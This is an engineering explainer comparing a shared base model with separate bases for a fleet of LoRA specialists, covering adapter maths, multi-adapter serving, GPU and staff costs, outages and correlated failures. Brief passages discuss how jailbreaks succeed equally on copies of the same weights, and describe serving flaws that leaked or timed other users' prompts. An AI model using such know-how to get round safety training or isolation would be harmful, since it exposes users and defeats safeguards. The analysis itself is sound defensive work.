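# One shared base model or separate base models for a fleet of LoRA specialists: failures, jailbreaks, updates and cost

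## What a fleet of LoRA specialists is, and what "separate" can mean

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) specialises a large language model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, instead of retraining the model itself, called the base model. One base model can work with many adapters, so an organisation can use the same base for a customer email model and a contracts model. A base model paired with an adapter is a specialist, and all the specialists an organisation runs make up its fleet.

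The alternative is to give each specialist, or each group of specialists, its own base. Sharing a base costs far less, particularly when most specialists sit idle most of the time. But a flaw in the shared base, an attack that works on it, or an update to it can affect every specialist at once. How much separate bases help depends on what "separate" means, because two machines can run copies of the same model.

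### Base models, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers usually set these numbers in two stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes both for the Llama 3 models. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text (about 15 trillion words and word fragments for Llama 3), and it learns grammar and much about the world. The pretrained model does not yet behave like an assistant, so in post-training developers train it further on example conversations and human preferences to make it follow instructions. They also add safety training, which makes it refuse some requests.

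Meta released the models from both stages, for example Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where 8B stands for 8 billion parameters. Many developers call only the first kind a "base" model, but an adapter can be added to either, and its base is whichever frozen model it is added to. An organisation that wants refusals from the start needs an instruct model.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each job ends with a complete new model as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the Microsoft paper that introduced the method, instead froze all the original weights and trained only a correction to them. For one weight matrix (a rectangular table of weights, of which a model has hundreds) the correction looks like this:

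W′ = W + γBA

- W is the base model's matrix, with d_out rows and d_in columns. It never changes.
- A is a small trained matrix with r rows and d_in columns.
- B is a small trained matrix with d_out rows and r columns, so that the product BA has the same shape as W.
- r is the rank, a small number such as 8 or 16 that the person training the adapter picks.
- γ is a constant that scales the correction. Hu and colleagues set it to α/r, where α is another constant, which reduces the need to retune the training when r changes.
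- W′ is the matrix that the specialist uses in effect.

For example, suppose W has 10 rows and 10 columns, so 100 weights, and r is 1. Then B is a single column of 10 numbers and A is a single row of 10. Their product is a 10-by-10 correction to W, in which the entry in row 3, column 7 is the third number of B times the seventh number of A. So 20 trained numbers adjust all 100 weights. The adjustments cannot vary freely, though, because every row of the correction is a multiple of A. If r is 2, the correction is the sum of two such products, which takes 40 trained numbers.

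A rank-r adapter needs r × (d_in + d_out) numbers for a matrix of d_in × d_out weights, and the gap between the two counts widens quickly as the matrix grows. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model has matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for one of these needs 16 × 8,192, or 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Across all the weight matrices in the model's 32 layers, the adapter has about 42 million parameters, roughly half a percent of the model.

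Such a small correction often doesn't reduce quality, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines. The study compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The two methods did equally well on small and medium-sized sets of instruction and reasoning examples, provided that the adapter covered all the network's layers and not only the attention layers, where Hu and colleagues had put it. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its own attempts, even rank 1 was enough. LoRA fell behind when the training set held more information than the adapter could store, and in some settings when each training step used a large batch of examples.

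Thinking Machines also gives figures for roughly estimating capacity. Networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical training text contains about 1 bit per token (a word or word fragment). Ten thousand examples of 500 tokens each therefore contain about 5 million bits, while the rank-16 adapter above can store about 84 million. The storage figure applies to very long training, so the real margin is smaller, but most specialist jobs in a company probably fit well within it. If LoRA greatly reduced quality, that alone might lead an organisation to want separate, fully fine-tuned models. As it is, an organisation choosing between shared and separate bases can mostly leave quality aside and consider what happens when something goes wrong.

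### What a specialist inherits

When a specialist processes an input x, each adapted matrix produces Wx + γBAx. Wx is the base model's full computation, and γBAx is what the adapter adds. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so every specialist is identical to the base model before its first training step. Training then changes the behavior that the examples cover, so a few thousand examples of well-routed support tickets change how the specialist routes tickets and little else.

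The tokenizer, the fixed procedure that splits text into tokens before the model processes it, is not part of the adapter. If Llama 3's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, splits a product code awkwardly, it does so for every specialist in the fleet. The specialists also start with the base model's knowledge. Llama 3's pretraining data run to the end of 2023, so a 2025 rule change is missing from every specialist on that base until someone adds it to their training examples or prompts. If the base model has had safety training, each specialist starts with the same refusals and the same gaps in them. An adapter can overwrite some of this, including refusals that its owner wanted to keep.

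*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested how well inherited flaws survive fine-tuning. It measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, were each trained with LoRA on two sets of instruction data, using three random seeds for each combination. The trained models' biases grouped mainly by base model rather than by fine-tuning data, which suggests that the biases came mostly from the base. On a measure of how cleanly groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base scored 0.104, by fine-tuning data 0.028 and at random 0.014.

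Those scores are low, and 0.104 indicates loose clusters. Some biases also varied widely between seeds, from close to zero in one fine-tune to strong in another, so a specialist does not inherit a flaw at a fixed strength. Itzhak and colleagues repeated the comparison on versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned, without LoRA. The base model still affected the biases more than the fine-tuning data did, even though full fine-tuning can change every weight.

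### A bank with 20 specialists

Fleets like this are common in business. NVIDIA, which sells software for running them, gives the example of IT service teams that use separate adapters to summarise bugs, route tickets and answer questions from company documents. It also mentions customers who need hundreds or thousands of adapters on one base.

A hypothetical bank illustrates the trade-offs. It runs 20 specialists on one safety-trained base model with 8 billion parameters. Eight are public, and customers type to them directly about matters such as card disputes, mortgages and lost passwords. The other twelve are internal and summarise fraud alerts, check loan files, draft replies to complaints and help programmers. A few specialists are busy all day, while many handle a handful of requests an hour.

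The blast radius of a fault or an attack is the number, or share, of the bank's specialists that it affects. A bad adapter file that breaks only the mortgage specialist has a blast radius of one, while a fault in the base that garbles every specialist's answers has a blast radius of 20.

Failure correlation is how much more likely one specialist is to fail on an input when another fails on it. Suppose the bank has one specialist check loan files and a second review the first one's work, and each makes a mistake on 2% of files. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 4 files in 10,000. If they always make mistakes on the same files, both are wrong on 200 in 10,000, and the second check catches nothing. Each specialist's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

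Update coupling means that when a base changes, its specialists must be retested, retrained or retired. It arises because B and A are corrections to one particular W. With a different W, the same correction may have a different effect or may not fit at all. NVIDIA's *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* documentation requires the model on the server to match the adapters' base. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page tells developers who build on its on-device model to train a new adapter for each version of the toolkit, because each version matches a particular system model.

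### Five degrees of separation

If the bank decides that its public and internal specialists should not depend on the same base, it could mean at least five different things.

| Degree of separation | What it would look like at the bank | What the specialists still have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One server process | All 20 adapters run on one loaded copy of the base | The running program, its hardware and every base weight |
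| 2. Separate copies of the same weights | Public and internal specialists run on different machines, each with its own copy of the base | Every base weight, and so the tokenizer, knowledge, refusals and flaws |
| 3. Different versions in one family | Public specialists use one release of a model, internal ones the next | The developer, usually much of the data and the training methods, sometimes the weights themselves |
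| 4. Separate pretraining runs on the same data | Two bases that a developer trained from scratch in the same way | Data, design, tokenizer and safety training, but no trained weights |
| 5. Different developers | Two bases from two unrelated companies | Overlapping web text and public training sets, and occasionally weights |

At the first degree, the specialists can look more separate than they are. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning with LoRA* documents server software that lists the base and each adapter as separate available models, and whoever sends a request picks one by name. An employee of the bank would see 21 models, the base and its 20 adapters, even though they all run in one process.

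Moving to the second degree fixes some problems and leaves others exactly where they were. If the machine with the public specialists crashes, the internal ones keep working. The bank can also try a new base on one machine before it touches the other. But a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse, works because of how the weights respond to that input, and both machines hold the same weights. Run the same specialist on both and a jailbreak has the same chance of success on each, even if the luck of word-by-word sampling makes a single attempt fail on one and succeed on the other. Different adapters and instructions do shift the odds between specialists. They would shift them just as much on a single machine. **Copying the same weights can contain a crash, but it cannot contain a jailbreak.**

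The third degree is hard to judge from the outside, because a new version number may mean a fresh pretraining run or a reworked copy of the old model. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed statistical tests that compare two models' weights for signs of common descent. They identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2 models, with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. A bank that moved its internal specialists from Llama 3.1 8B to one of these Llama 3.2 models would still be running weights that descend from the old model, despite the new name and size.

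The fourth degree is the first in which the base models' weights differ. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, all with the same safety training. Models from different runs broke on noticeably different jailbreaks, while two models built on the same run broke on nearly the same ones. One run was repeated from its own random seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Tiny differences in how the processors carried out the arithmetic still made the result resemble a different run much more than a copy. Models that shared only their starting weights were no more alike in which jailbreaks broke them than models that shared neither starting weights nor data order.

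This does not quite match Zhu and colleagues' definition, under which two models are independent if they began from independent random weights. That definition suits their purpose of tracing where a model came from. For the bank, it is too strict about starting weights, given what Chang and colleagues found. It is also too lenient, because it counts a model as independent even if its developer trained it on the other model's answers, from which it could well pick up mistakes. The fourth degree is mostly a research arrangement for now. The largest models in the jailbreak comparison had 1 billion parameters, an eighth the size of the bank's base, and developers seldom offer a second run of a commercial model.

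That leaves base models from different developers as the widest separation a bank can readily buy, though even these are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models from different companies pick the same wrong answers much more often than chance would predict, especially when both models are accurate. Models from different companies can also derive from the same weights. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2 70B. A bank can check for shared ancestry when both models' weights are openly released, but for a closed model it would have to take the developer's word.

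## How one server runs many adapters, what it saves and how it fails

One server can run 20 specialists for little more than the cost of one, because the base model they share does nearly all the arithmetic and a GPU can apply its weights to many requests at once. But sharing a server also puts all 20 specialists' requests and stored text inside one program, where a single bug can affect all of them.

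### A batch on its way through the server

Suppose four requests reach the bank's server together, two for the card-dispute specialist, one for mortgages and one for loan files. The server handles each request in two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the GPU fully busy. During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through all the model's layers.

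Decoding one request at a time uses a GPU inefficiently. At each step the GPU reads all 16 GB of the base model's weights from memory, whether it is producing a token for one request or for each of thirty. Servers therefore group requests into batches. In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found that going from 1 request to 32 lengthened a decoding step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds when the texts were short, so the GPU produced about 27 times as many tokens per second. With longer texts, the step grew from 17 to 34 milliseconds, and throughput rose 16-fold.

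Ordinary batching works only when all the requests are for exactly the same model, and the bank's four requests are for three different specialists. LoRA offers a way around this because its correction is a separate term. If request i uses adapter a(i), each adapted matrix has to produce

y_i = Wx_i + γB_a(i)A_a(i)x_i

The first term uses the same W for every request, so the server stacks the four inputs and multiplies them by W in one operation. It then computes the second term separately for each adapter, handling the two card-dispute requests together, and adds the results. Because the bank's adapters are small, the second term takes less than 1% as many multiplications as the first. After each step, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones take their places.

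The GPU's memory has to hold the base weights, the adapters in use and the KV cache. For each token, the model computes numbers called keys and values that all later tokens need, and the server caches them to avoid computing them again. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 of these numbers per token, which take up about 131 KB at 16 bits each. A 2,000-token conversation takes up about 260 MB, while one of the bank's adapters, with 42 million parameters at 16 bits, takes up 84 MB.

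*LoRAForge* (2026) and *InfiniLoRA* (2026) both describe how adapters and the cache compete for GPU memory in a large fleet. Servers therefore keep only some adapters on the GPU and the rest in main memory. When a request needs an adapter that isn't on the GPU, the server copies it over while the current step runs, evicting another adapter if necessary. Chen and colleagues put the copying time at about 2 milliseconds and a decoding step at about 30, so the user would hardly notice the delay. Copying a whole 16 GB base model over the same connection would take at least half a second.

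The cached keys and values depend on the adapter too, because the adapter changes the matrices that produce them. If all 20 specialists' prompts begin with the same page of bank policy, the server needs a separate cached version of that page for each specialist. It must also track which version belongs to which specialist.

### From Punica to the 2026 measurements

Punica's main contribution was a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, which computes the correction terms for many different adapters at once. Chen and colleagues found that a batch of requests for different adapters ran about as fast as a batch for a single adapter. On a fixed set of GPUs, Punica handled 12 times as many requests as the serving systems of the time, which treated every specialist as a separate model. It added 2 milliseconds of delay per token. Its scheduler sent each new request to the busiest GPU that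 still had room, which let lightly used GPUs empty out so the operator could give them back.

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) mainly addresses memory use. As adapters of different ranks and conversations of different lengths are loaded and removed, they create gaps in memory that are hard to fill. S-LoRA stores both in same-sized pages in one pool, so any free page can hold part of either. It also uses the queue to predict which adapters the next batch will need and loads them early.

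On one 80 GB GPU, S-LoRA handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 small adapters on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and 7.61 with 2,000 adapters. Sheng and colleagues also merged each adapter into its own full copy of the base model and ran the copies side by side on the same GPU. Five copies handled 2.04 requests per second, and with 100, the GPU ran out of memory.

In late 2023, the company Predibase released LoRAX, a ready-made open-source server based on these ideas that fetches an adapter when a request first needs it. Two other open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang, now do the same, and most recent measurements use vLLM.

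Newer measurements show a larger slowdown from adding adapters. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept a batch at 256 requests and raised the number of different adapters in it from 8 to 128. The time for a decoding step rose from 36 to 80 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 22 to 49 milliseconds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. S-LoRA's nearly flat results are consistent with this, because Sheng and colleagues counted all the adapters available to the server, only a limited number of which could be in any one batch, while Li and colleagues counted the adapters in a single batch.

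Part of the slowdown comes from vLLM itself. It sets aside GPU work for each adapter as if the whole batch were using it, so an adapter with 10 requests out of 256 gets 16 blocks of work when it needs one. Sizing the work to the largest group of requests cut the adapters' share of the running time by about 28%. With only 20 adapters, the bank is much closer to the end of this range with the least slowdown.

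Li and colleagues also tried switching off a request's adapter partway through the answer and letting the base model finish it. Combined with better sizing of the GPU work, this raised throughput up to threefold, with an average relative accuracy loss of 2.89% on mathematics, coding, medical and science tasks. Switching adapters off early would be risky for any specialist whose adapter provides its safety behavior, because the base model alone would generate the end of the answer.

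Adapters also account for a larger share of the delay now that base models run faster. Many operators store the base's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which speeds up the shared computation but not the adapter's. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) found that one rank-64 adapter delayed a single request on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in vLLM by 16% with a 16-bit base, 26% with an 8-bit base and 43% with a 4-bit base. Their software overlaps the two computations, and on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs it cut the time per token by 12% to 24% for models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

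Merging the adapter into the weights would remove the delay, but then the server could no longer batch different specialists. Tran and Yu point out that merging into a low-precision base can also lose part of the specialist's training, because a 4-bit weight can take only a few values and a small correction often rounds to zero.

Differences in adapter size also slow serving. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes production servers with hundreds of adapters on one base, where mixing high-rank and low-rank adapters slowed the whole batch. Placing the adapters more carefully across machines met the same speed targets with up to 50% fewer GPUs. The bank can avoid most of this slowdown by training all its adapters at the same rank.

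### Memory and GPU counts at the bank

With N specialists on one base, the memory needed is the size of the base plus N times the size of an adapter, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) sets out. With N separate models, it is N times the size of the base. For the bank:

- 20 separate models: 20 × 16 GB = 320 GB
- One base and 20 adapters: 16 GB + 20 × 0.084 GB = 17.7 GB, or about 18 GB

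The shared version fits on one 80 GB GPU and leaves about 62 GB for the cache. The separate models would fill four such GPUs and leave no room for the cache. At 4 bits per weight the gap is smaller, with the separate models taking about 80 GB and the shared version 6 GB. A second base for the internal specialists would add only 16 GB to the shared version, so memory is a strong argument against having 20 bases but only a weak one against having two.

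Fleets with thousands of adapters can save more by compressing them. In *Compress then Serve* (2024), adapters share outer matrices, and each adapter has only a small middle matrix of its own. Such a fleet would share more than its base model, so an error in the shared matrices would affect every adapter that uses them.

Memory sets the minimum number of GPUs, and traffic usually decides how many more the bank needs. Let load_i be the number of requests per second for specialist i, and let capacity be the number that one GPU can handle. Since nobody can rent part of a dedicated GPU, each count has to be rounded up:

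- Separate models: the sum over all specialists of ceil(load_i / capacity)
- One shared base: ceil(total load / capacity)

Here ceil means rounding up to the next whole number. Suppose one GPU handles 5 requests per second. On a quiet day, four of the bank's specialists, two of them public, get 2 requests per second each, and the other 16 get ten an hour. The table compares this with two heavier loads, and includes a version with one base for the 8 public specialists and another for the 12 internal ones.

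| Load | 20 separate models | Two bases | One shared base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists at 2 requests per second, 16 at ten per hour | 20 GPUs | 2 GPUs | 2 GPUs |
| All 20 at 6 requests per second | 40 GPUs | 25 GPUs | 24 GPUs |
| All 20 at 24 requests per second | 100 GPUs | 97 GPUs | 96 GPUs |

Rounding up adds less than one GPU per specialist, so 20 separate models need at most 19 more GPUs than one shared model, however heavy the traffic. Sharing saves the bank 18 of 20 GPUs on the quiet day and 4 of 100 at the heaviest load.

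Even those 4 may disappear, because a separate model can run with its adapter merged into its weights, at least at 16 bits, and so avoid the extra computation of an unmerged adapter. If unmerged adapters reduced a shared GPU's capacity from 5 requests per second to 4.7, the shared fleet would need 103 GPUs at the heaviest load, more than the separate models would need. Sheng and colleagues found a similar crossover on a single GPU, where merging was faster with one adapter but slower with more than two, because the server then spent its time switching between them.

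**If a specialist has enough traffic to keep its own GPUs busy, running it on a different base model takes no more GPUs than running it on its own copy of the shared one.** The large savings come from sharing a base among specialists that are idle most of the time.

*Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) cites an October 2026 rental price of $4.59 an hour for an H200, one of NVIDIA's large data-center GPUs. At that price, one GPU costs about $40,000 a year and the quiet day's 18 GPUs cost about $724,000. This is a high estimate, because an 8-billion-parameter model also runs on smaller, cheaper GPUs. The bank would also want spares. With one per base, the quiet day takes 3 GPUs for one base, 4 for two bases and 40 for twenty.

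### Pooling GPUs across different bases

The comparison so far assumes that every separate model has its own GPU, even if it gets ten requests an hour. An operator with many different models can instead run several in turn on the same GPU. The best published case for this comes from Alibaba's cloud business, which hosts models for other companies. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 94% of the 779 models in one sample of Alibaba's traffic received only 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs.

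The simplest way to share a GPU is to load two or three models at once, but then memory runs out. Another is to swap models in when a request arrives and out when it finishes. Xiang and colleagues show why this helps less than one might expect. If M models each receive λ requests per second at random, and a request takes T seconds to answer, the average number of models with at least one request in progress is

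E[m] = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

When each of 100 models receives a request about every 27 seconds and takes about 17 seconds to answer, an average of 46.55 models are busy at any moment. An operator that swaps models only between requests therefore needs about 47 GPUs, although total traffic is just 3.7 requests per second.

Aegaeon switches models in the middle of answers. It generates some tokens with one model, moves that model's cache out, loads another model in under a second and returns to the first before its users notice a pause. In Alibaba's service, this cut the GPUs needed for 47 models by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. The service had no visible breaches of its speed targets over the 70 hours that Xiang and colleagues report.

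That result is impressive, but it needs qualifying. The baseline was generous, at about 25 GPUs per model. The paper's figure of seven models per GPU counts only the ten GPUs used for decoding. Another six handled prefill, so the test ran 70 models on 16 GPUs, or about 4.4 models per GPU. The latency targets were also loose, at 10 seconds for the first token and 100 milliseconds for each later one. When Xiang and colleagues tightened them to 2 seconds and 20 milliseconds, Aegaeon no longer did better than loading two models side by side. Aegaeon also cannot batch requests for different models together, because their weights differ, and a shared base gets most of its efficiency from that batching.

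On the bank's quiet day, pooling would still remove most of the waste. Each of the 16 quiet specialists has a request in progress less than 5% of the time, so on average fewer than one is active. One or two GPUs could probably serve all 16, even if each had its own base. With one GPU for each of the four busy specialists, the bank would need five or six in total, compared with 20 without pooling and 2 with a shared base. The 16 waiting bases would take up 256 GB of main memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory. Work on this kind of sharing continues. *Prism* (2025) shifts GPU memory between models, and *Coral* (2026) serves several models on a mix of GPU types.

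However, pooling brings back a shared program. Aegaeon moves the caches of different models through common memory, and Xiang and colleagues warn that making these transfers in the wrong order can corrupt the answers. If a bank bought separate bases to isolate faults and then pooled their GPUs, the bases would share serving software again, even though their weights remained separate.

### What each extra base costs in staff time

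GPU counts leave out the staff time each new base requires. Someone has to test the base for harmful answers and gaps in its knowledge, set up its prompt format and server settings, and monitor it in use. Lawyers have to read its license, which may restrict some uses even when the weights are free. The bank's purchasing and risk departments will probably want their own review of each developer. The bank needs 20 sets of tests for the individual specialists whether it has one base or 20.

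If this work takes 12 person-weeks per base each year, at $4,000 a week, staff time costs $48,000 per base. For a second base, that is slightly more than the cost of one extra GPU. For 19 extra bases, it is $912,000, more than the $724,000 for the 18 extra GPUs. These staffing figures are a guess, and a bank with strict approval rules could easily spend several times as much. Pooling GPUs doesn't reduce staff costs, so it makes two or three bases more affordable, but 20 would still be expensive.

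### Faults that a separate copy contains

Some faults can spread only among specialists served by the same running program. If the bank moved its internal specialists to a second machine with its own copy of the same base, these faults could no longer spread between public and internal specialists.

The most worrying failures are leaks of text. NVD's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in vLLM that could give one user part or all of the answer meant for another user in the same batch. A number in the GPU code could grow too large for the space reserved for it, which made the program read the wrong user's data. Version 0.27.0 fixed it. On the bank's single server, a customer asking about a lost card could have received an internal summary of a fraud alert. With two machines, public and internal requests would never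 be in the same batch, but customers could still have received each other's answers, so the bank would have needed the fix either way.

A server can also confuse one prompt's cache of past tokens with another's. Servers reuse cached keys and values when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, and they recognize that text by a short code computed from it. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183* describes how an attacker could make two different texts produce the same code in vLLM, so that the server would answer one prompt using the cache from another. Tenable's *CVE-2025-25183* page lists version 0.7.2 as the fix. In a fleet of adapters, the code has to cover the adapter as well as the text. Otherwise, if two specialists received the same prompt, one would continue from the other's computation even without an attacker.

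Reusing the cache can also reveal what other users send, because the server answers faster when the beginning of a prompt is already cached. By timing the responses, someone could find out whether another user had recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025), an advisory in an open database of vulnerabilities, reports that with a shared beginning of 8 tokens, timing separated cached from uncached prompts with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The severity rating is low, 2.6 out of 10 according to OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), and version 0.9.0 of vLLM has a patch. If the server already keeps a separate cache for each adapter, only users of the same specialist can spy on each other this way, and moving other specialists to a second machine would not protect those users.

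Crashes and overload are more ordinary failures, and separate copies help most with these. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) describes a flaw in SGLang's adapter management that let a remote user bring down the service, although exploiting it was difficult. In one shared process, a failure while handling one adapter can stop all 20 specialists. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026) describes a vLLM flaw that let a single customer with valid access use up the server's memory and request slots. In October 2026, the vulnerability tracker vuln.today listed an SGLang flaw that let outsiders cancel other users' running requests.

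A server can be overloaded without an attack. If a card payment system fails and thousands of customers write in at once, requests to the fraud team's specialist have to wait in the same queue. S-LoRA handles such peaks by dropping requests that would probably be answered too late. This protects the other requests, but it doesn't give a fraud alert priority over a question about opening hours. The bank could reserve some capacity for each specialist on a single server, but putting the internal specialists on a second machine is more reliable, because they keep their capacity even if the public server stops.

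### Faults that separate copies have in common

Other faults spread through what the machines share, such as the serving software, the request router or the update process. The best public account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which explains why the company's Claude models gave worse answers in August and September 2025.

Two of the three bugs affected several models at once. A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, occasionally putting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious errors into code. A separate change to the code that picks the next token set off a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Having separate weights did not protect these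 models. Neither bug affected customers who reached the models through other companies' platforms, because those platforms used a different serving setup.

The third bug most closely resembles sending a request to the wrong adapter. Starting on August 5, Anthropic's system sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. After a routine load-balancing change, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had much worse results than others.

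The fault was hard to find because nothing crashed. Anthropic's tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the fix came a month after the bug began. A LoRA fleet could fail without crashing too. The server software that NVIDIA documents lists the base model and its adapters under separate names, so one wrong name in a settings file would send the mortgage specialist's requests to the base model without its adapter. The answers would still be fluent and mostly sensible, lacking only what the adapter had taught.

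Separate machines don't prevent this, since Anthropic's misdirected requests went to separate groups of servers. Merging each adapter into its own copy of the base would prevent the server from skipping the adapter, but a request could still reach the wrong copy. A cheaper precaution is to send each specialist, every hour, a few test prompts that only the right adapter answers in a particular way. After the incident, Anthropic planned to run quality tests continuously on its live system.

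Updates to the serving software can also take down many machines at once. OpenAI (2026) reports that a routine deployment on February 12, 2026 caused some of its server clusters, which were carrying most of ChatGPT's traffic, to reject requests. Successful requests fell by about 35% at worst, and the service recovered within 20 minutes. If the bank installed a faulty update on both its machines on the same afternoon, it would lose all 20 specialists, whether they ran on one base model or two. Updating one machine a few days before the other avoids this and costs almost nothing.

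Customers who fine-tune OpenAI's models have seen specialists built on one base model fail together while other models kept working. An undated incident record from OpenAI describes a partial outage that affected only fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini. In November 2025, mani.doraisamy reported on OpenAI's developer forum that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1-nano were failing while those of GPT-4.1-mini still worked (*All GPT-4.1-nano Fine-Tuned Models Returning “Model Not Found” Since Today*). Another customer in the thread counted 57,000 errors in 73,000 requests in one day. OpenAI's staff later acknowledged that the models had recovered.

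In the forum thread *Gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini family fine-tuned models failing* (2026), a customer reported a similar failure on February 19, 2026. They said every request to their fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini models began to fail that evening, while the base models still worked. OpenAI did not confirm this in the thread.

These cases are a weak argument for a second base. A customer with specialists on both nano and mini would have kept half of them in November, but the base's weights were probably not at fault, since several customers got their nano specialists working again by sending the same requests through OpenAI's older programming interface. A second base also doesn't help when a fault affects models on both bases. Pulvirenti (2026) reported in *Microsoft Foundry*, a February post on Microsoft's support forum, that fine-tuned models on two different bases had disappeared together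 from one Azure account. For outages like these, the bank would do better with a second hosting company, or with a plain base model and a long prompt as an emergency substitute.

Copies of the same base have an advantage over different bases when a machine fails. The surviving machine already has the right base in memory and can load the missing adapters in milliseconds, whereas adapters made for another base would not work on it. OpenAI (2026) had a similar problem on February 10, 2026, when demand exceeded the capacity of one group of GPT-5.2 servers for 105 minutes. Engineers moved in compatible servers, but they also briefly assigned some incompatible ones, which caused a second, smaller disruption. If one of the bank's machines took over for another in this way, public and internal requests would run in one process again. If the bank had separated them to keep customers away from internal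 text, it would need a spare machine for each group.

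## How often specialists make the same mistakes

Specialists on one base can make the same mistakes even when every server works properly, because they all start from the same weights. If one misreads an unusual date format, the others may well misread it too. A second base helps only if it avoids some of those mistakes, and even models from unrelated companies share many of them.

### One failure on average, or twenty at once

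Suppose a new kind of document reaches all 20 of the bank's specialists, and each has a 5% chance of mishandling it. On average one specialist fails, because 20 × 0.05 = 1, and this is true whether or not the failures are related. Correlation changes the spread around the average. For N specialists that each fail with probability p:

- Expected number of failures = Np
- Variance of that number = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

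Here ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two specialists. It is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. Each specialist contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each ordered pair of specialists contributes ρp(1 − p). Twenty specialists make 380 ordered pairs, so the pairs contribute more to the variance than the individual specialists do once ρ exceeds about 0.05.

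The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is roughly how far a typical result lies from the average. For the bank, it is about 1.0 failures at ρ = 0 and 4.1 at ρ = 0.9. Correlation also raises the chance that another specialist fails when one has failed. This chance is p + ρ(1 − p), which is 5% at ρ = 0 and about 90% at ρ = 0.9.

How often all 20 specialists fail together depends on how the failures group, as well as on ρ. One simple possibility is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because of something they share. The middle rows of this table assume that a common cause sometimes makes all 20 specialists fail, and that they otherwise fail independently. Each specialist fails 5% of the time in every row.

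| How the failures arise | ρ | Standard deviation | At least one fails | All 20 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 1.0 | 64% | about 1 in 10²⁶ |
| Common cause on 1% of occasions | 0.19 | 2.1 | 57% | 1% |
| Common cause on 4.5% of occasions | 0.9 | 4.1 | 14% | 4.5% |
| Always together | 1 | 4.4 | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, the common cause accounts for only a fifth of each specialist's failures, but it raises the chance that all 20 fail at once from almost zero to 1%.

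At least one specialist fails on 64% of occasions if the specialists fail independently, but on only 5% if they always fail together. The bank should still prefer independent failures if its staff can take over from one or two specialists but not from 20. It is better off with failures that coincide if a single failure is about as bad as 20, perhaps because any leak of customer data must be reported to the regulator.

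Correlation does the most harm when one specialist checks another's work. If each has error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p). For the bank's two loan-file specialists, with their 2% error rates, the number of errors that get past the second check in 10,000 files is 4 at ρ = 0, about six times as many (24) at ρ = 0.1, and 102 at ρ = 0.5.

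### Separately written programs still fail together

Engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification, the system runs every version, and a majority vote decides the output. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) describes renewed experiments with the idea now that language models write code cheaply. The method's appeal depends on the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

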